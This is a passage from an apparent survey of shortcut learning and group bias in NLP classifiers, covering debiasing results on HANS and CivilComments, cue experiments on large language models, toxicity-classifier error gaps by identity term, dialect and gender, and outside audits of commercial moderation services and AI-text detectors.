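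Product-of-experts training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 63.8 per cent. A version that also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label reached 65.0 per cent. Accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. The HANS results varied widely between training runs. The three BERT models trained with the ordinary version scored 37, 51 and 75 per cent on pairs where the words overlap but the answer is not entailment. RoBERTa already scored 74.5 per cent on HANS without debiasing and gained only 4 points.

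Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used SNLI to test a simpler relative of product-of-experts training. It gives less weight to training examples on which a hypothesis-only model is confident, without multiplying any probabilities. The main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0 per cent, and its accuracy from 89.3 to 89.1 per cent. The change in agreement is hard to interpret because a perfect model would still agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, and Mathew gives both 45.8 and 57.7 per cent for how often that is.

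The best method depends on the task. Last-layer retraining worked best on CivilComments, but it did not help on HANS and lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points. Product-of-experts training did much better on HANS, but reached only 66.0 per cent worst-group accuracy with BERT on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's representation already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so changing how the last layer weights identity terms is enough. The inference shortcuts involve sentence structure and all three labels, which may require changes deeper in the model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

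Worst-group accuracy can rise without reducing total errors across the groups. With product-of-experts training, BERT's average accuracy over the 16 combinations was 77.6 per cent, almost the same as without debiasing. The version with UNMASK's rules was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, for all eight identities, than versions that used cues from simpler searches. A moderator would have to decide whether fewer false alarms justified missing more abuse.

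Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, trains a model on data from several sources in which a cue's link to the label varies, and penalises the model for relying on relationships that don't hold in every source. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that the method led text classifiers to reject shortcuts even when the sources differed little and some labels were wrong. When the cue was meaningful, however, the penalty's strength needed careful adjustment.

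### Large language models

Greater scale weakens some shortcuts but does not remove shortcut learning. Better pretraining also does not help equally with every cue. RoBERTa, which is similar in size to BERT but had more pretraining, scored 22 points higher on HANS. But on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy before debiasing was 3 points lower than BERT's.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared BERT with three larger models by planting cues in training data. They fine-tuned each model on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, on comments labelled with emotions, and on beer reviews. In the Yelp data, for example, they added the word "honestly" to a share of reviews that rose with the star rating: 0% of one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of five-star reviews. They then tested the models on one set with the same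 pattern and on an "anti-test" set with the pattern reversed.

Zhou and colleagues also tested less obvious cues. They replaced "honestly" with any of 15 similar expressions, or began each text with a sentence naming either a country or a city. The places in the test sets did not appear in training, so a model had to learn the categories and not just particular names. They also used a language model to rewrite texts in a formal or casual style, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

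The table shows how much F1, averaged over the labels, fell from the ordinary test to the anti-test on the emotion data. The drop would be close to zero for a model that ignored the cue.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Similar expressions | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual style | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
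| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

The effect of the country and city cue almost disappeared in the larger models, but the style cues still had strong effects. Rewriting the texts may have changed the emotion or rating they express, which could explain part of the style effect. Size alone did not predict robustness. On Yelp, the word "honestly" lowered Llama 2 13B's score by 56 points, compared with 4 for Llama 2 7B and 31 for BERT.

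On the beer reviews, the models had to predict the mouthfeel rating. Zhou and colleagues combined each text with an aroma review that had the same rating, then mismatched the ratings in the anti-test. Llama 3 8B lost 23 points, about as many as BERT, while Llama 2 7B lost only 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtle features more easily and so become more likely to rely on them. They also tried three training methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none worked for every cue.

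More recent models still learn shortcuts when developers fine-tune them. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI and two other datasets. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where a known shortcut agrees with the label and examples where it does not. To reduce this gap without retraining, they subtracted the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones and split each matrix of changes into components ranked by size. Keeping only the largest 5 to 20 per cent of the components narrowed the gap by 23 to 68 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

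Sun and Troitskii think fine-tuning stores the main patterns of the task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones. Keeping randomly chosen components worked less well than keeping the large ones, so size matters. But discarding some of the changes from fine-tuning also moves a model back towards its original state, and the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from this.

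Sun and Troitskii put a marker at the start of every negative film review in the training data and none of the positive ones. Before fine-tuning, a model with 0.5 billion parameters classified about 87 per cent of reviews correctly. Afterwards, it got only about 51 per cent right on a test set balanced for the marker. Qiu and colleagues found similar results with placeholders for missing evidence.

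A prompted model isn't trained on examples of the task, but it may have learned a shortcut in pretraining. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning since updated with newer models, contains an accidental cue: a statement's content appears in the accompanying paragraph when the answer is "true" or "false", but not when it is "uncertain". A rule based on word overlap gets 71.8 per cent of the answers right. On the questions this rule gets wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy was 10.5 points lower than on the whole test, and GPT-5.5's was 5.6 points lower, though those questions may also be harder for other reasons. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that language models tended to do better on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words, but this too is only a correlation.

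Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, altered the input instead. They deleted all the nouns from inference pairs and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered pairs − chance) / (accuracy on original pairs − chance).

Seven language models that answered without first writing out any reasoning kept 36 to 70 per cent on MNLI. Qwen3.8-27B kept 63 per cent, which meant its accuracy fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The seven models kept only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a dataset with hypotheses written to fool strong models. Scale made little difference on MNLI. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70 per cent.

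MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took new premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for them, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight language models studied kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75 per cent) than on the cue-avoiding pairs (37 to 57 per cent). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the cue-avoiding pairs. The pattern therefore depends on the cues and not on whether the models had seen the pairs before. The experiment was small, with 168 and 148 pairs, and the cue-avoiding hypotheses were also longer.

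A model may lose accuracy more slowly on damaged text for reasons other than a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on medical questions that come with a passage of evidence, and the models did well without the passage, apparently because they had already learned the answers. A model that relies on cues when the nouns are missing may also not need those cues when the text is complete. All eight models correctly labelled at least 93 per cent of the complete versions of the new pairs written to avoid cues.

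## Error rates compared across dialects, identity words and gender

Editing a text shows whether a classifier responds to a cue, but not which groups its mistakes affect most. To measure that, researchers sort labelled texts by group and compare the classifier's error rates across the groups. A group can consist of texts that mention certain people, texts in a certain dialect, or biographies of men or of women.

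Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, with these results:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and flagged | 890 | 340 |
| Offensive but missed | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless and passed | 60 | 540 |
| True positive rate | 890/900 = 99% | 340/400 = 85% |
| False positive rate | 40/100 = 40% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 88% |

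The true positive rate is the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The classifier is more accurate on dialect A than on dialect B, yet its false positive rate is four times as high on A. Only a tenth of the posts in A are harmless, so mistakes on them hardly lower the accuracy.

Whether the false positive rate or the true positive rate matters more depends on how the classifier is used. On a discussion site, false positives silence people, and a low true positive rate leaves users exposed to abuse. In recruitment, a low true positive rate means the classifier overlooks qualified people. If both rates are the same for every group, the classifier meets a fairness criterion called equalised odds.

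### Identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of these classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so probably more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. Other identity terms, such as "atheist" and "feminist", were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

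To compare error rates between terms, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 of them into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same sentences, differences in error rates must come from the terms themselves. The researchers summarised the differences as

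Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|,

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the examples and FPR_t the rate on those containing term t.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost always harmless, to the training data. They chose passages containing the over-represented terms, so that texts containing each term were toxic no more often than average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

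The balanced data reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29 per cent, while the random passages increased them by 5 per cent. Overall performance barely changed. The imbalance in the training data was therefore one cause of the false positives, but most of the variation remained.

Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how a site uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a certain score, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish those they approve, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others.

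Error rates also depend on the score at which a site starts flagging comments. AUC does not depend on this cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Dixon and colleagues proposed a version for comparing groups, called pinned AUC, but *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found it ineffective when groups differ in their share of toxic comments, as they usually do.

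Borkan and colleagues replaced it with several measures, three of which are AUCs for different pairs of comments. In the first, both the toxic and the harmless comment mention the group. In the second, only the harmless one does, and a low value warns of false positives. In the third, only the toxic one does, and a low value warns of missed abuse. They applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring service. The later version used Dixon and colleagues' balancing method. These are some of the results on the template sentences:

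| Term | Both sentences contain the term, early version | Only the harmless one does, early version | Only the harmless one does, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| "gay" | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "lesbian" | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| "transgender" | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The early version separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when both contained "homosexual". But a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57 per cent of the time, so no single threshold could have worked for both groups.

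Balancing helped much less when both sentences were harmless. A harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group in about 98 per cent of pairs in the early version and about 97 per cent in the later one. Scores for the sentences with "gay" had fallen enough to separate most of them from toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless sentences.

Borkan and colleagues found more bias on the real comments of CivilComments than on the templates. Raters had marked 8 per cent of all comments as toxic, but 28 per cent of those that mention gay people. On these comments, the later version of Perspective improved mainly on texts of under 100 characters, where Dixon and colleagues' method had added the most data. It did not improve for groups for which no extra harmless examples had been added, such as Black people. Templates are good at revealing large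 faults tied to single words, but a classifier that does well on them may still do poorly on real comments.

A stronger pretrained model does not remove the problem. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets. The model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless tweets that mention minorities in neutral terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and 65 per cent of harmless tweets that contain swear words. They also tried a method related to product-of-experts training to make the model rely less on swear words. Overall accuracy fell from 94 to 90 per cent, and the false positive rate for neutral identity terms rose from 10 to 14 per cent.

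### African American English

A classifier can also treat people unequally because of how they write. African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained neural classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. A statistical model estimated whether each tweet was in African American English or in "white-aligned" English, meaning English typical of mostly white areas.

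| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller dataset** | | |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| **Larger dataset** | | |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, hate or spam labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

In the smaller dataset, the classifier was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, but its false positive rate was five times as high, much as in the invented example of dialects A and B. In the larger dataset, the classifier favoured white-aligned English in both kinds of error. It wrongly labelled fewer of those tweets as abusive and missed far more of the abusive ones.

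These rates are accurate only if the crowd workers' labels are correct, which is doubtful. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Workers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could be offensive to someone in 42.5 per cent of their ratings. The figure was 33.1 per cent for workers shown the dialect and 30.1 per cent for those shown the likely race.

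Part of the bias is therefore in the labels. The published false positive rates are probably too low, because a classifier that repeats an annotator's mistake is counted as correct.

The experiment does not show how much of the change came from knowing the dialect alone. Workers in the second and third groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and saw examples. They may have followed this hint, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Only information about race made a statistically significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

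In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) checked whether the problem was specific to a few datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of tweets, then applied all five classifiers to tweets by people who mostly used either "black-aligned" or "white-aligned" language. The table gives the share of tweets that received each label.

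| Training tweets and their annotators | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by 17 terms; researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Partly the same tweets; activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Selected from a hate speech lexicon; crowd workers | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Selected by ten keywords and phrases; researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
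| Random sample plus lexicon matches; crowd workers | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The disparity appeared regardless of who had labelled the training data, including feminist and anti-racism activists. However, the rates measure how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly, because nobody had labelled the tested tweets for abuse. The higher rate for black-aligned tweets shows bias only if those tweets are no more abusive than white-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues also assume this in a similar comparison.

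To reduce the effect of vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues repeated the test on sets of tweets that shared a particular word. One of these words was a variant of a racial slur that African Americans often use without hostility. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on lexicon matches called 58 per cent of the black-aligned tweets with this word hate speech, compared with 65 per cent of the white-aligned ones. But it labelled nearly all tweets in both groups as either hateful or offensive. The word was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, so treating everyone who uses it equally would still affect Black users far more.

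### Inferring dialect and authorship

The dialect comparisons in both studies depend on the same statistical model, which learned word patterns from the locations of tweets and census data on the racial make-up of those areas. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognizing dialect from written text "tricky and contended". Davidson and colleagues also warn that the comparison may be circular. If the model identifies African American English partly by words that annotators tend to find offensive, the dialect will be associated with offensive labels regardless of any other cause.

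Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations between dialect and toxicity labels remained. The exception was the correlation with the "hateful" label in the larger dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two forms of the slur. They also tested their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0 per cent for African American authors and 13.5 per cent for white authors. The gap between inferred dialects had been larger, at 38.7 against 18.5 per cent.

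The survey result makes it unlikely that the dialect model created the whole disparity. But inferred dialect correlated only weakly (0.21) with being African American in the survey, so rates by dialect and rates by race are not interchangeable. Some African Americans rarely use the dialect on Twitter, which may explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

A separate experiment shows how such a disparity can arise without any identity terms. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers of authors from two groups. Positive examples outnumbered negative ones by four to one in one group, and the ratio was reversed in the other. A classifier trained to tell happy tweets from sad ones labelled 47 per cent of sad tweets by white authors as happy, compared with 23 per cent of those by Black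 authors. It missed 21 per cent of happy tweets by white authors and 63 per cent of those by Black authors.

The same pattern appeared for authors' gender and age on another task. With training data balanced within each group, the groups received positive predictions at similar rates. This is good evidence that classifiers can learn a link between a group's writing style and a label. The four-to-one ratio is artificial, though, so the size of the effect here is a poor guide to its size in ordinary datasets.

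Removing dialect bias is harder than removing the effect of a single word. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier when a second model can recover the dialect from its internal representation. The paper reports a substantial fall in false positives on African American English with little loss of performance. Zhou and colleagues found that their classifiers still flagged the dialect too often after other debiasing methods. They had more success changing the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets into white-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged its translation harmless. They call this a proof of concept because a translation can lose the original's meaning.

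### Gender gaps in occupation prediction

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare true positive rates. For occupation y and gender g, the gap is

Gap(g,y) = TPR(g,y) − TPR(other gender,y),

where TPR(g,y) is the share of people of gender g in occupation y whose occupation the classifier predicts correctly. They trained three classifiers, from a logistic regression over words to a recurrent neural network. In all three, the gap for women was closely related to women's share of the occupation, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. The classifiers tended to recognise women less often than men in mostly male occupations, and more often in mostly female ones.

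De-Arteaga and colleagues call the result compounding imbalance. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in their test data. The logistic regression recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones. Women's share of the correctly identified surgeons was therefore

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6 per cent.

A recruiter who relied on the classifier would start with a pool in which women were even rarer than in the profession. This calculation leaves out people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, but measures of bias amplification include them.

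The effect grows if each round of selection supplies the candidates for the next. With the same two recognition rates, women's share would fall to about 4 per cent after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran simulations in which the gap between these rates changed with women's share, and the imbalance again grew over time. The simulations added no new candidates to the pool, so they illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast outcomes. If the original imbalance came from discrimination, the classifier would add to an existing injustice.

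Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. But some large gaps remained, and the correlation between the gaps and women's share of the occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining text still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. The best was right 68.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance. Words that helped the prediction included "women", "husband" and "mother". Many other words were slightly linked to gender, too many to delete them all.

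Without the explicit gender markers, the neural occupation classifier gave more attention weight to words such as "women", which suggests that it used them as proxies for gender. Attention weights are only an indirect sign of what affects a prediction, however. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different fields. The network gave some weight to "women" even in occupations with little or no gender gap, so equal true positive rates do not prove that a classifier ignores gender.

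The same pattern appears in RoBERTa. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found a correlation of 0.78 between its true positive rate gaps and women's share of each occupation. The correlation was still 0.75 when they removed biographies from the test set so that each occupation had as many women as men. Precision, by contrast, here the share of people labelled as surgeons who are surgeons, depends on how many surgeons of each gender are in the test set. Its correlation with women's share was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on the balanced one, so an auditor who looked only at precision could draw opposite conclusions about the same model.

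### When group gaps and gender swaps disagree

Comparing outcomes for men and women captures differences from any cause, while swapping "he" and "she" in the same biography isolates the effect of explicitly gendered words. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that these swaps changed between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of predictions, depending on the classifier. For example, some female rappers were classified as models unless their biographies used male pronouns.

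Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, compared a statistical measure of gender bias with a causal one. The statistical gap is the difference in true positive rates between women and men. The causal gap is the difference between the rates on female and male versions of the same texts. For BERT and a related model trained on *Bias in Bios*, the causal gap was closer to zero than the statistical gap in nearly every occupation. In a few occupations, including DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs in at least one of the models.

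A simple word-based classifier shows why the causal and statistical gaps differ. When Chen and colleagues set its weights for all explicit gender words to zero, swapping those words could no longer change any prediction, so the causal gap disappeared. The statistical gap remained in most occupations because men's and women's biographies still differed in their other words.

A remedy can therefore reduce one kind of gap without reducing the other. Training on gender-swapped copies of the biographies brought BERT's causal gaps close to zero but did not significantly reduce its statistical gaps. Chen and colleagues also tested BERT on comments from CivilComments that mention women or men. The table gives the share of toxic comments mentioning women that the model recognised minus the share for comments mentioning men, in percentage points.

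| Training method | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Examples weighted by gender and label | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Both methods | +0.6 | +1.1 |

The ordinary model missed more of the abuse in comments about women than in comments about men, yet it was more likely to recognise a toxic comment when the gender words were female. Both can be true because the real comments about women and men differ in other ways. Weighting the examples reversed the first gap and doubled the second. Combining the methods did better than ordinary training on both measures, although the estimates vary by a point or two between runs.

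To test whether "she" changes a decision, an auditor needs to swap the gendered words in the text. But only a comparison of error rates between men and women will count a female surgeon who is missing from a recruiter's list because the classifier overlooked her for her hobbies or choice of words. Swaps can also produce nonsensical sentences, and they miss any gender cue that is not on the list of words to change.

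### Language models used for moderation

The error rates for African American English come from small classifiers trained in 2019, so they are not estimates for current language models. Some newer models do have unequal error rates. For example, the small Qwen model that Proskurina and colleagues trained on *Bias in Bios* had different error rates for men and women.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open moderation systems in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, language models that check whether messages are harmful. The test contained harmful and harmless messages with similar wording, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked harmful messages above harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy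 of individual native speakers.

In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so greater capability widened the gap between the languages where systems did best and worst. The study compares languages, not dialects or genders, so it does not show whether guard models still penalise African American English.

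Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. A system that recognises almost nothing in Arabic and lets every message through has a false positive rate of zero for Arabic, but it gives Arabic-speaking users no protection from abuse.

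## Audits of deployed classifiers from outside

Companies that sell text classifiers usually let customers submit texts and read the scores, but keep the parameters and training data secret. An outside auditor can still change an input and see how the score changes. For example, the auditor could submit many pairs of harmless sentences, such as "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight". If the first sentence in each pair regularly gets a higher toxicity score, the word "gay" affects the score. With labelled texts, the auditor can also calculate error rates for each group.

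### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, used these methods to audit moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, added Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent the five services about 5 million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled English texts. The table gives error rates for two of these: CivilComments, where most of the abuse is explicit, and SBIC, where posts often only imply hatred.

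| Service | CivilComments: harmless but flagged | CivilComments: hateful but missed | SBIC: harmless but flagged | SBIC: hateful but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services missed more of the hateful texts in SBIC than in CivilComments. Some may have had an advantage on CivilComments, because Jigsaw published that dataset and the researchers suspect that Amazon trained its service on it. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on CivilComments but only 0.70 on HateXplain, a collection of short, mostly explicit posts.

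On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicitly hateful and harmless statements, Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones and flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet its AUC was 0.83, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more hateful statements without flagging most of the harmless ones.

The services were generally most accurate on texts about women and less accurate on texts about LGBTQIA+, Jewish and disabled people. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues compared groups by pinned AUC, but avoided its main weakness by balancing the hateful and harmless texts within each group.

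To isolate the effect of identity terms, they swapped 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority. This gave 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. For each pair they calculated

d = s(text with majority term) − s(text with minority term),

where s is the service's score for hate speech. A negative average means that the minority term raises the score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the most negative averages overall, and the average for "gay" was −0.24. Terms for Latin American people, by contrast, often lowered the score. The effects were mostly larger in harmless sentences, probably because a sentence that is already hateful has a score close to the maximum.

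The swaps did not explain every difference in error rates. Google's service often flagged harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the terms for Muslims did not change its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service may have reacted to other words, such as "Islam".

They also used the explanation method SHAP, which hides different combinations of words in a text and averages how much the score changes when a particular word reappears. SHAP works with query access but takes so many queries that the researchers applied it only to misclassified texts from two datasets. Even that required over a million queries. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to false positives on ToxiGen were identity terms. Words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to missed hate speech.

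Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 misclassified texts with their word scores and sorted the mistakes by apparent cause. Neutral sentences containing an identity term made up 27 per cent of the causes for Microsoft's false positives, compared with 6 per cent for Perspective's. They also found mistakes in the datasets' labels, judging 13 per cent of Perspective's apparent false positives to be hateful.

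The word scores are weaker evidence than the swaps. Because the researchers explained only the misclassified texts, they could not tell whether "gay" raised the score just as much in texts that the services classified correctly. The readers also relied on the word scores to decide what had caused each mistake, so an unfaithful explanation would have misled them.

### Dialects and languages

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested how six existing tools score African American English. The tools were Perspective, two versions of the open toxicity classifier Detoxify, and three sentiment tools. Spelling alone could change a toxicity score substantially. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. The standard version of Detoxify gave them 0.03 and 0.76.

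Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, YouTube film reviews and transcribed interviews. The highest-scoring fifth of tweets had Perspective scores of at least 0.25 among those with none of these expressions, and at least 0.55 among those with one or more. In all three kinds of text, the expressions were still associated with higher Perspective scores after the researchers accounted for swear words, grammar and other features. This was also true of the version of Detoxify designed to reduce bias, except on tweets.

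They then looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but scores at opposite extremes. In 48 per cent of the 568 pairs from YouTube, the sentence with the worse score contained more of the expressions, and in 37 per cent it contained fewer. The difference was much larger in the interviews, where the figures were 77 and 12 per cent of 243 pairs. These figures combine all six tools, so they do not show how much Perspective contributed.

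The dictionary is also an imprecise measure of dialect. White interviewees used its expressions about as often as African American interviewees did, nearly once per sentence, which means that many of the entries must be common in other varieties of English. The study is good evidence that certain informal expressions raise toxicity scores, but it does not reliably estimate the penalty for speaking African American English.

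Sabadin and colleagues, whose own tests covered only open systems, also reviewed earlier research on moderation across languages and cultures. They argue that classifiers both wrongly flag speech and miss abuse because they classify a message by its vocabulary and not by what it does. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an older sibling planning a surprise or from an adult grooming a child, and a service that receives only the message cannot distinguish the two. Classifiers often make the opposite mistake with reclaimed slurs, flagging harmless uses as abuse. In one earlier test, two research models and two commercial services correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of such uses, and the commercial services did worst.

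Sabadin and colleagues expect systems that recognise harmful behaviour to treat languages more evenly, but they have not tested this. Two of the three work for a company that builds such systems.

An audit can easily exaggerate the differences between languages. Suppose a service has a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 texts per language. Chance alone will produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. The auditor needs about 200 texts per language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others.

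### Updates and the end of Perspective

Perspective was still available in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw is not helping customers move to other tools.

The closure of Perspective affects language model development and research as well as comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers used it to measure the toxicity of the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flagged harmless text in African American English, developers could remove that text from the training data, and an evaluation that also relied on Perspective would not reveal the mistake.

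Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it, so the same text could receive different scores on different dates. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. The change of version also altered the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity test.

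Outside auditors may not know which version of a service they have tested. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues repeated their error-rate and swap tests after a few months and got consistent results, but these results don't show how later versions would perform. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service while keeping the same name.

A published archive preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to recalculate error rates after the service closes, but they will no longer be able to edit a text and see how its score changes unless the archive also contains the edited version.

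### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools, universities and journals use another kind of classifier to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5 per cent of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

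Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to predictable wording. Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict each word of a text from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

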